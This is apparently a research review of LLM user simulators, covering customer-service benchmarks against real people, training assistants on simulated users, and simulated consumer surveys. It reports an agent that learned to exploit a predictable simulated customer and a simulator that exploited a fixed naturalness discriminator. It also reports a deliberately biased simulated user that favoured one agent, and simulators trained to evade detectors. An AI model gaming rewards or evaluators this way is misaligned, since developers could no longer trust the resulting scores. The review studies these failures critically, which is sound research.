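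The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four are average similarities, one for each of the four kinds of behaviour. The fifth is 100 minus the calibration error, and the sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The next table shows how three of the simulators scored. The column for people compares different groups of participants with one another, so its scores are a realistic upper limit for the simulators.

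| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| 100 minus calibration error | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Agreement of ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |

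DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, at 76.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the bottom because it didn't write like a customer, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people. So someone who only wants to estimate how often an agent will succeed might do better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with DeepSeek-V3.1. Bernard and Balog's earlier warning that realistic simulators can predict poorly applies here.

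The behavioural scores are also limited because they rely on word lists and simple text patterns. The error-reaction score counts frustrated or accusing words anywhere in a conversation, even if the agent has made no error. Because most of the features are averages, a simulator could also score well by playing 165 customers who all behave much like the average person.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Among OpenAI's models, the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, lower than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored lower than the smaller, older Claude 3 Haiku. The newer models' training as assistants may partly explain this. Four models fine-tuned to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, partly because they followed the long instructions poorly.

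Telling a simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the simulator expressed doubt too often, its messages contained even more dashes, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt on 50 tasks, so a better prompt may exist.

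After each conversation, the participants rated the agent in a survey. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it gave higher marks than the participants did for almost everything about the experience. Its average rating was higher by 55% of the scale for whether the agent felt human and by 18% for overall performance. It gave slightly lower marks than people did for whether the agent had completed the task. A developer who relied on such ratings would overestimate how much customers enjoyed the service.

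The participants' ratings also often disagreed with the database check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. The program may still have been right, since a participant may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong item. But some of τ-bench's tasks contained errors. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the benchmark's maintainers now mark the original version as outdated and released corrected tasks in March 2026.

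### Easier customers, except on the hardest tasks

In the March study, the agent succeeded with 63.6% of the people, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators. The highest rate with a simulated customer was 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as an "easy mode" for agents, because the simulated customers offer information early, stay patient and cooperate when the agent makes a mistake.

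The gap looks even larger with newer models. Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, reported in October 2026 that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users but 82.4% to 84.4% of the customers played by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Simulators fine-tuned on human conversations or behaviour came within 10.3 points of the human figure.

The human figure and the human scores for the four kinds of behaviour match those that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2 as the agent, so the conversations with people probably come from their March study. If so, the comparison changes both the customer and the agent, and some of the gap of about 20 points may be because GPT-5.5 is a better agent than GPT-5.2. The March study's gap of up to 14 points doesn't have this problem.

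In the January study, too, simulated customers were easier on average, with a success rate of 50% compared with 45.2% for Americans. Its finding that simulators understate success on the hardest tasks seems to contradict these results, but it concerned only one of the six levels, and the way the researchers defined that level made it almost inevitable. The level contained tasks on which the agent had failed in every simulated run, so a single success with a person was enough to show that the simulator understated success.

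Chance also affects these results. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a simulated task will still fail five runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some tasks in the hardest group would have produced successes in further simulated runs. The same effect makes the simulator seem to overestimate success on the easiest tasks. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole 30.8%, and there may be tasks that the GPT-4o customer got wrong every time but people did not.

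Both findings can be true of the same simulator. Suppose that on the hardest 10% of tasks, the agent always fails with simulated customers but succeeds with 31% of people, and that on the other 90% the simulator overstates success by 20 points. Compared with the agent's average with people, the hardest tasks lower the simulated average by about 3 points and the others raise it by 18, so the simulator overstates success by about 15 points overall.

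It is less clear why people are harder to serve. *UserProxyBench* found that early disclosure barely affects the score, which suggests that it explains little of the gap. But that result comes from comparing simulated conversations with one another, and a real customer who can't find an order number may cause more trouble than a simulated one who mentions it late. The January error analysis suggests another explanation, that people more often misunderstand, skip or change part of what they were told to ask for. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) tests separately whether simulators reproduce these failures, and finds that several methods for making simulators more faithful to individual users were worse at reproducing who caused a failure.

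### A simulator that favours one agent

Because simulators can be wrong in so many ways, developers need a reliable way to test them. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), a different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, checked four existing suites of measures for judging simulators. They ran the suites on simulators with deliberate faults.

The team started from real sessions in which people worked with an agent to make things such as web apps, games and design files, not from customer-service conversations. A language model received a profile of the original user and repeated the session with a new agent. Each session had a normal version and a version in which the simulated user had one of ten faults. Some faulty users had the wrong goal or ignored requirements, and others approved broken work. In the favouritism version, the simulated user was told to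 excuse one agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback.

A suite detected a fault if at least one of its measures gave the faulty version a reliably lower score.

| Suite | Faults detected, out of ten | Detected favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | 6 | No |
| VISTA | 5 | No |
| SWE-Together | 6 | No |
| Behavioural part of the User-Sim Index | 0 | No |
| The team's own suite | 10 | Yes |

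Favouritism is hard to see in a single conversation, because a satisfied customer who forgives a mistake may sound natural. Existing suites mostly test for naturalness and consistency. In *VISTA* (2026), human raters judged whether simulated users sounded human, made sense and stuck to their goals, but not whether they held different agents to the same standard. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people tried to pick the real user from pairs of sessions and chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. That result doesn't show whether the simulator treated different agents fairly.

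This bias is worse than general leniency for a company choosing between two agents, because it can reverse their ranking. It can arise unintentionally, since language models acting as judges can give higher ratings to text from their own model family.

Some scores were higher when the simulated users behaved badly. VISTA's best measure scored groups of sessions in which the simulated users approved broken work higher than groups of normal sessions about 99% of the time.

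A simulator with no added fault made a similar mistake. Its simulated user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered two image files, while another delivered only text prompts to paste into a separate image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

The new suite detected favouritism by ranking the agents on simulated users' reactions and comparing that ranking with one based on real users. This requires a lot of human data, about 1,000 real sessions per agent, and it wasn't very sensitive. Agreement between the rankings fell by 0.04 with the biased simulator, while SimulatorArena's corresponding measure fell by 0.03, too little to count as a detection. The new measure distinguished a biased set of sessions from a normal one almost perfectly when all the sampled sessions with the targeted agents came from the biased simulator, but barely better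 than chance when only a tenth did.

The perfect score of ten should also be read with some caution, because the same team chose the faults and designed the suite. The zero for the User-Sim Index is a little unfair, since Zhou and colleagues designed the index for customer service and the November test left out its ratings and calibration scores.

The team then used its suite to compare six simulators without added faults. MIMESIS-9B came last, although its calibration error of 6.9 points on τ-bench was the lowest of any simulator that Phan and colleagues tested. This may be partly because it saw only the agent's messages and not the files the agent had made. Still, a simulator that scores well on customer-service tasks may not score well on app-building tasks.

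### People acting out a script

The human participants in both τ-bench studies were paid to play customers, following written instructions and discussing products they had not actually ordered. This design isolates the effect of the simulator well, because people and language models work from the same script with the same agent. The results are strong evidence that current simulators write, react and rate differently from people in that situation.

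These results are much weaker evidence about how often an agent would succeed in a real shop. τ-bench accepts only one final database state, so if a participant misreads the script and asks for the wrong lamp, the agent fails even if it does exactly what the participant asked. A real customer has no script to misread and normally asks for the lamp they want. Since participants caused most of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues examined in tests with people, the success rates of 45.2% and 63.6% may underestimate how often agents would succeed with real customers.

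Other differences work in the opposite direction. A real customer may have a problem that isn't in any script, lose patience and leave, or argue because their own money is at stake. A participant who loses nothing when a refund goes wrong has less reason to check it or complain. Nobody knows how these effects balance out.

A few of the short messages may also reflect the habits of paid participants rather than of customers, because somebody who receives a fixed sum for a set of tasks saves time by typing "Daiki Johnson 80273". Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove conversations with poor role-playing or careless survey answers. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject unusual but genuine behaviour, the remaining conversations would make people look slightly more like simulators than they are.

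Researchers can use records of real customers instead of scripted ones, but they can't rerun the same customer with a different agent. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) used pseudonymised conversations from technical support. Very small models fine-tuned as customers, including one with half a billion parameters, produced fairly realistic conversations. In contrast, human judges and a classifier gave a prompted GPT-4o-mini very low scores. This supports the τ-bench finding that ordinary assistant models make unnatural customers, although some judges knew little about technical support and could have missed unrealistic problems.

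A company with its own customers can also test changes on them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank compares simulated conversations with real ones, uses the simulations to find promising changes to its agents, and then measures business results after making them. The simulator only has to suggest which changes to try, since the results with real customers show whether they helped.

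## Assistants trained on simulated users and then tried on people

In May 2026, Suh and colleagues tested whether role-played users are good enough for training an assistant, even though they behave differently from people. They trained several copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare some of the copies. The copy trained with an ordinary role-played user did no better with people than the untrained assistant, while the one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real chat logs won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant.

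### Four simulated users

All four simulators used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as their underlying model. Each received a short description of what the user wanted, such as turning a website into a PDF.

- The basic role-played user wrote every message itself. Its prompt told it to act as a human, make vague requests at first and occasionally make mistakes.
- The role-played user with real openings began with a message that a real person had sent, and the model wrote the rest.
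- The role-played user with personas also began with a real message. It then behaved in a randomly chosen way, such as being impatient, typing carelessly or asking things the assistant couldn't know.
- The fine-tuned user began with a real message too, but it had learned to write the later ones from chat logs.

The logs came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Suh and colleagues removed duplicates, conversations in other languages and those that opened with frequently pasted text. They kept 301,396 of about 838,000 conversations and trained the simulator on 268,636 of those kept.

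Chat models normally learn to write the assistant's side of a conversation. Here the roles are reversed. If *z* is the description of the user's goal, *u* stands for the user's messages and *a* for the assistant's replies, training lowers:

L = −Σ log p(*u*\_t | *z*, *u*₁, *a*₁, …, *u*\_t−1, *a*\_t−1)

The model reads the assistant's replies but learns to write only the user's messages. It also learns when to end the conversation, because an end marker follows each real user's last message. Naous and colleagues had used this method, which they described as "flipping the dialogue", to build a simulator called UserLM in 2025.

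The logs don't include the users' goals, so another language model read each whole conversation and summarised what the user wanted. This gives the simulator some hindsight, because a user who changed their mind halfway through may appear to have had the final goal from the start.

### Practising with a simulated user

The assistants began as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. Two larger models scored every practice conversation on how well the assistant had addressed the user's goal and how useful and clear its replies were. The judges had the description of the goal, but the assistant had to infer the goal from the messages.

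The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task, so the assistant held five conversations from each starting point. If they scored 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, the average would be 7.4, and training would make the replies in the conversations that scored 8 and 9 more likely and those in the other three less likely. In the persona version, all five conversations used the same persona, so that the assistant wouldn't lose points for meeting a more difficult user. One training run took about 100,000 simulated conversations and three days on eight graphics processors.

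The simulator doesn't give the score, but as the environment's transition function it determines which situations the assistant practises. Once the user has sent an opening message, the probability of the rest of the conversation is a product over turns:

Π π(*a*\_t | *o*\_t) · *U*(*u*\_t+1 | *o*\_t, *a*\_t)

Here *o*\_t is the conversation up to the user's latest message, π is the assistant and *U* is the simulated user. Training changes only π, so any quirk of *U* stays in the practice conversations. For example, the role-played users almost never ended a conversation, so an assistant trained with them rarely encountered a user who left. The fine-tuned user usually ended the conversation when the real person had.

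### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited the participants through Prolific and randomly assigned each one to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants picked a topic from a list and wrote to two anonymous assistants, whose replies appeared side by side. For at least five turns, they chose the better reply, explained why, and continued the conversation from it.

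| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-played user vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user vs trained with the basic role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

At least 90 people judged each pair. The intervals account for the correlation between one person's choices, which El and Zou's significance test did not. The basic role-played user may have helped a little, since the true win rate could be almost 55%, but the fine-tuned user clearly helped more.

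Participants often found the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user more personal and better at keeping track of the conversation, though they sometimes found its replies too long or too literary. They liked that the assistant trained with the role-played user wrote complete drafts, but often found that its writing was stiff and used too many bullet points.

The fine-tuned user started with real messages and then wrote more realistic ones than the basic role-played user did. The human test can't show how much each difference contributed to the benefit. Participants didn't try the assistants trained with the other two role-played users, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

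The assistants also shared one conversation, so each often had to respond to a history that its rival had partly written. This makes the test better for comparing individual replies than for comparing the ability to guide a whole conversation.

### Results on WildBench

Suh and colleagues compared all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat. Each assistant wrote only the last reply in a conversation. Each conversation had its own checklist of about 11 items, and three language models that had not been used as judges in training voted on whether the reply satisfied each item. The assistant whose reply satisfied more items won the comparison.

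| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-played | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-played, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-played, real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real openings account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the basic role-played user and the fine-tuned one, and personas add another 1.1. So a developer who can't fine-tune a simulator may still get part of the benefit by starting simulated conversations with real requests. The ranking was the same when Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an assistant half the size.

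WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned user, because the benchmark's conversations come from the same source as the simulator's training data. The human test doesn't have this problem, and the fine-tuned user's advantage was smaller there.

The difference between the fine-tuned and basic role-played users was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points of checklist items, followed by role-playing and editing. There was no significant difference in mathematics and coding, probably because success there depends mostly on getting the right answer. People tried the assistants only on writing, so 58.1% is probably too high for an assistant that mainly answers coding questions.

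### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues tested whether a larger or newer model makes a better simulated user by changing the model behind the simulator and training a new 3-billion-parameter assistant with each one.

| Simulator | Underlying model | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played with personas | Qwen2.5, 14B | 57.7% | 61.3% |
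| Role-played with personas | Qwen3, 14B | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Role-played with personas | Qwen3, 32B | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, 7B | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, 14B | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, 32B | 64.8% | 75.0% |

Using a better model to role-play users made no significant difference. This fits the customer-service results, in which more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Among simulators fine-tuned to act as users, larger models did help, but nearly all the improvement came between 14 and 32 billion parameters, whereas the simulator's ability to predict real messages improved more between 7 and 14 billion than between 14 and 32 billion. Only one assistant was trained on each simulator, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

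### Meeting unfamiliar simulators

Each assistant also talked to simulators it had not trained with. One was a new simulated user fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The table gives the judges' average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Each column shows the simulated user an assistant had trained with.

| User in the test | Untrained | Basic role-played | Real openings | Personas | Fine-tuned |
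|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later logs | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

All the trained assistants did about equally well when tested with the basic role-played user. A developer who tested only with that user would see a 20-point improvement but no reason to prefer one assistant over another. When tested with the fine-tuned users, the assistant that had practised with a fine-tuned user was clearly ahead, and its lead over the assistant trained with real openings grew as conversations got longer.

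These tests correctly predicted which of two trained assistants people would prefer, but they exaggerated the gains. The assistant trained with the basic role-played user improved by 12 points even when it talked to the fine-tuned users, yet people didn't prefer it to the untrained one. Unrealistic simulated users can't easily explain that gap. The judges may partly explain it, because the same two models that supplied the training reward also scored these conversations. When other models judged the assistant's replies on WildBench, the share of checklist items it satisfied was only 2.5 percentage points higher than before training. The human test also used different tasks, so it's hard to say how much the judges contributed.

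Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator. It read part of a real conversation from the logs, wrote the next reply and received a score for that reply alone. On WildBench, this assistant tied with the one trained on the fine-tuned user, winning 49.3% of their comparisons, and it beat all those trained on role-played users. WildBench suits this method because it also tests a single reply. In whole conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the one trained without a simulator.

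Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on what real people write, which chat logs provide directly. A simulator should matter more for skills that help later in a conversation, such as asking a question before starting work. The human test didn't include the assistant trained without a simulator, so it can't show how much the simulator added.

### Exploiting a predictable customer

The customer-service agent in *LOGIGEN* (March 2026) apparently learned to exploit one predictable simulated customer, and its scores with another customer fell late in training. A setting called temperature controlled how predictable the customer was.

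A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. At temperature *T*, the probability *p* of each word becomes proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). If three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1.0 leaves them unchanged, but at 0.1 the model picks the first word about 99.9% of the time.

The experiment trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model with a customer simulated by DeepSeek-V3.2, one with the customer's temperature set to 0.1 and the other with it set to 1.0. The copy trained at 0.1 earned higher rewards and earned them sooner, but its scores with a GPT-4.1 customer later fell. The scores of the copy trained at 1.0 stayed stable or improved with the GPT-4.1 customer and eventually overtook those of the other copy.

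Variety among simulated customers can help, for example when an agent can either ask a plain question or use a phrase that prompts one particular customer to give away extra information.

| Agent's approach | Success if the customer gives the usual reply | Success otherwise | Average if the usual reply comes 99.9% of the time | Average if it comes 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
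| Special phrase | 95% | 20% | 95% | 65% |

Training favours the special phrase when the simulated customer is predictable, but the plain question when the customer is varied. The plain question is also more likely to work with somebody else.

*LOGIGEN* describes the fall as a loss of true task competence, though no people took part in the test. In the paper's main result, the best agent, trained at temperature 1.0, completed 79.5% of tasks on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, up from 40.7% before training. But DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from the agent's familiarity with that simulated customer.

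Raising a simulator's temperature makes its output more varied, but not more like a person's. Suh and colleagues ran all their simulators at a temperature of 0.7, so differences in temperature can't explain why the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator was better.

### Simulators trained to pass for people

Fine-tuned users have their own weakness, which is that they often lose track of what they are supposed to want. The original UserLM sometimes ended a conversation before mentioning everything the user needed. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* introduces a successor, UserLM-2.0, which starts from a similar fine-tuned model and then undergoes reinforcement learning with this reward:

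reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that come up in the conversation. Termination adds 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after all the requirements have come up and subtracts 0.2 if it ends the conversation too early. Only the judge gets the detailed list of requirements. The simulator gets a general description of the goal, because it could copy out the list to get full coverage.

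A small model, the discriminator, judges naturalness by reading the user's messages and estimating the probability that a person wrote them. The simulator gets 1 point if the estimate is above 50%. In an early version of the experiment, the simulator exploited weaknesses in a fixed discriminator, so the researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on real and simulated conversations. They included some simulated conversations from earlier in training so that the simulator couldn't return to methods that had worked before.

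They then tested several simulators on 2,000 goals. A conversation counted as valid if it passed the quality check, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the requirements and evaded at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol, an ordinary assistant model playing a user, followed its instructions well but evaded a detector only 10.2% of the time.

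Fooling one detector out of three is a fairly easy standard, and two of the detectors were built in the same way as the one used in training. The simulator that scored 14.1% is the fine-tuned user that improved an assistant for real people in Suh and colleagues' experiment. A simulator can evidently be useful for training even if most of its conversations fail this test. The validity score doesn't show whether UserLM-2.0 would train a better assistant.

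### Recorded thoughts and difficult behaviour

Chat logs record what people typed but not why. Phan and colleagues tried to supply the reasons in MIMESIS, released in October 2026. They trained small Qwen3.5 models to predict people's next messages in 21.2 million examples from 62 collections. Much of this approach comes from OdysSim, an earlier 2026 project that trained a separate specialist for each simulation task and then combined what the specialists had learned in one model. MIMESIS uses the same tasks but trains one model on all of them together.

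The reasons came from ThoughtTrace, a collection of 2,155 conversations in which people reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. MIMESIS learns to write such a thought before each message, and the assistant sees only the message. Learning to write thoughts also repaired some damage from the earlier training on messages alone. Before it learned to imitate users, the larger model typically wrote about 540 words of reasoning on one test and scored 60.7%. After training on messages alone, it wrote 56 words and scored 25.7%. The finished MIMESIS wrote 583 words and scored 63.0%.

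Phan and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 search the ThoughtTrace conversations for user behaviour that makes an assistant's job harder. They identified 13 kinds, including adding new requirements halfway through, refusing to answer a clarifying question, and insisting on something the assistant has already said is impossible. By far the most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned.

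MIMESIS practised these behaviours in customer-support conversations, which GPT-5.5 scored:

reward = (2.0*e* + 1.5*p* + 1.0*n* + 0.5*c*) / 5

Here *e* measures how clearly the behaviour appears, *p* whether it comes at a suitable moment, *n* whether the conversation sounds natural and *c* whether the user sticks to the facts of the case. The reward is halved if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of acting it out. The larger model initially did this in 41% of its conversations. A third of the practice conversations had no difficult behaviour, so the simulator also learned to cooperate.

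Sticking to the facts counts for only a tenth of the reward, so a simulated customer could ignore the facts and still score 0.9. That could cause unfair failures like those in the customer-service tests.

Phan and colleagues next trained an agent with 8 billion parameters in five simulated environments, such as travel planning and customer service, using either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the user. They tested it in those five environments and three new ones, with nine other simulators as the user. The table gives average scores over all eight environments.

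| Simulators in the test | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | Trained with MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general-purpose models | 26.0 | 29.4 | 30.8 |
| Four models trained to simulate people | 26.2 | 29.7 | 31.4 |
| All nine | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |

The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with each of the nine simulators. In the coached version, another model read the simulator's private thought and next message, then wrote a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training strengthened the parts of the agent's reply that fitted the note. This resembles El and Zou's text feedback, except that the notes concern individual replies. The simulator invents these thoughts, so coaching could also teach the agent to satisfy needs that real users don't have.

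The paper's conclusion claims "transfer across held-out simulator models", which is all these tests show. Suh and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, because tests with unfamiliar simulators correctly predicted which of their two trained assistants people would prefer. But one of those assistants gained 12 points with unfamiliar simulators and showed no measurable gain with people.

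### Users whose messages arrive incomplete

If difficult users make better practice partners, training with users who leave things out should help an agent deal with such users. Telling a simulator to be vaguer makes this hard to test, because the instruction may also change what the simulated user wants or knows. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by running the user's finished replies through a program that gave each sentence a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]". The user didn't know what had been lost, as on a bad telephone line, so this differs from a user who refuses to answer.

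They trained agents on the shop tasks in τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. The table gives success rates for the larger agent, which had 4 billion parameters.

| Agent's training | τ²-bench, complete messages | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, complete messages | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
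| Complete messages | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| 40% masked, new method | 51.0% | 42.7% | 87.1% | 81.5% |

Standard training with incomplete messages didn't make the agent reliably better at handling them. On τ²-bench, it also made the agent worse with users whose messages were complete. Mixing complete and incomplete messages, or removing more sentences as training went on, didn't reliably help either.

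This is consistent with the *LOGIGEN* result, because a higher temperature changes how a customer says something, while masking can remove a fact the agent needs, such as the day of a booking. If the agent doesn't recover that fact, it fails however well it handles the rest of the conversation, and ordinary training gives little indication of which turn caused the failure.

A prompt warning that messages might be incomplete made agents ask about five times as often after a masked message, but changed their success by less than two points. The agents were poor at recognising what was missing, and flagged as missing about half of the details they had already received.

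In Bao and colleagues' new method, the agent notes what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. Training then compares turns from different conversations that had reached the same point, and gives a turn extra credit if its conversation went on to do better than the average from that point. With the larger agent on ToolWOZ, this raised success with masked messages from 74.8% to 81.5%. The evidence is not yet strong, because three runs of one setup differed by as much as 6.1 points, and the new method also began with a short round of fine-tuning that the standard one lacked. The fine-tuning alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since another method with the same fine-tuning did much worse.

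### Old chat logs and small assistants

A simulator fine-tuned on WildChat imitates people who used that service in English, mostly with models that are now several generations old. People may write differently to an assistant they expect to be more capable. The test with later logs suggests that a year or two makes little difference to which assistant looks best, but both sets of logs come from the same project and may represent similar users.

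Training also changes the assistant, so its replies become less like those in the logs. The fine-tuned simulated user then has to react to situations it has never seen, and may respond unrealistically in ways the assistant can exploit. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from random points in real conversations and simulating only the next few turns. This limits the build-up of errors but gives the assistant less practice at planning ahead. Collecting new conversations with the updated assistant would be more reliable, but it brings back the expense that simulation was supposed to avoid.

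It is also unclear whether the results hold for the large models in commercial assistants. A model with 3 billion parameters has a lot to learn about following a conversation. A much larger one might gain less from the same training and might also be better at finding a simulator's weaknesses. In some settings that Eshuijs and colleagues tested, larger models were worse than smaller ones at resisting users who wanted approval, though they were better in others.

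The human test can't show whether training made the assistant less truthful, because blog posts and personal statements contain few claims that a participant could check. Training with the fine-tuned user didn't significantly change numerical accuracy on WildBench, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure doesn't test for invented facts like those in El and Zou's sales pitches. According to the prompt for the basic role-played user, less knowledgeable users "might not notice incorrect statements". That is realistic, but it means the simulated user may not object when the assistant makes something up, so the judges have to catch it.

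## Simulated consumers in product research

Before a company launches a new shampoo, it often describes the idea to a few hundred people and asks how likely they would be to buy it. A simulated panel could answer the same question in an afternoon, and its ratings could also serve as the reward for training a model that writes product descriptions. Maier and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, compared simulated consumers' answers with human answers to 57 such surveys.

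The study comes from PyMC Labs, a data consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive, a personal care company. Both have an interest in a good result, because PyMC Labs could win business with the method and Colgate-Palmolive could spend less on surveys.

Each survey described one product idea for the American market to between 150 and 400 people and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy it. In total, 9,300 people answered, each in only one survey. For each person, GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash played a consumer with the same age, gender, income and other known details, and answered the same question about the same product.

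### From a written reaction to a rating

When the models had to reply with a number, they mostly chose 3. The human ratings averaged 4.0, while GPT-4o's averaged 2.96 for products shown as images, and its average hardly changed from one product to the next. This is probably because 3 is a safe answer for an assistant model that has no need for the products. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 made little difference, so the clustering around 3 wasn't just a result of the models picking the most likely of many plausible answers.

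Semantic similarity rating lets the simulated consumer answer in words instead. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares the answer with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. If γ\_r is the answer's similarity to statement *r*, and γ\_min is the lowest of the five similarities, the answer counts towards each rating in this proportion:

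p(r) = (γ\_r − γ\_min) / Σ (γ\_k − γ\_min), summed over *k* from 1 to 5

Suppose a simulated consumer writes "I'd probably try it if it isn't too expensive". The similarities below are invented.

| Rating | Similarity to the reference statement | After subtracting 0.60 | Share of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very unlikely to buy) | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 20% |
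| 4 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 5 (very likely to buy) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 33% |

The answer's average rating is 4.0. Without the subtraction, every rating would get between 18% and 22%, because an embedding model scores any two sentences about buying something as fairly similar. The subtraction also forces one rating's share to zero. Maier and colleagues describe an adjustment for this but didn't use it in the study. They averaged the results over six sets of reference statements, because consumers can express the same intention in different ways and different sets gave slightly different ratings.

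The similarity score is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the simulated and human ratings. If 30% of people but 50% of simulated consumers gave a rating of 3 or lower, and no other gap was larger, the score would be 0.80. For GPT-4o with images, semantic similarity rating raised the score from 0.26 to 0.88.

However, the ratings can have a realistic spread even if the simulated consumers all agree. If 200 of them wrote the sentence in the example, the panel's results would still show 7% choosing 2 and 33% choosing 5.

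The reference statements also need careful wording. Maier and colleagues adjusted theirs by hand for the same 57 surveys they used to test the method, so it may do less well on new ones. In a test on 69 texts, *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) found that using natural rather than formal wording improved accuracy by 29 percentage points. With natural wording, the method gave the expected rating for 65% to 77% of the texts, compared with 87% when Claude rated them directly and 83% when GPT-4o did.

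### What 90% of human reliability means

The study's best-known result is that simulated consumers reached "90% of human test-retest reliability". Nobody took a survey twice. Maier and colleagues randomly split each survey's participants into two halves and calculated how strongly the average ratings of the 57 products in one half correlated with those in the other. They did the same with one human half and a simulated panel of equal size, repeated everything 2,000 times, and divided the averages:

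share of human reliability = average correlation (people, simulated consumers) / average correlation (people, other people)

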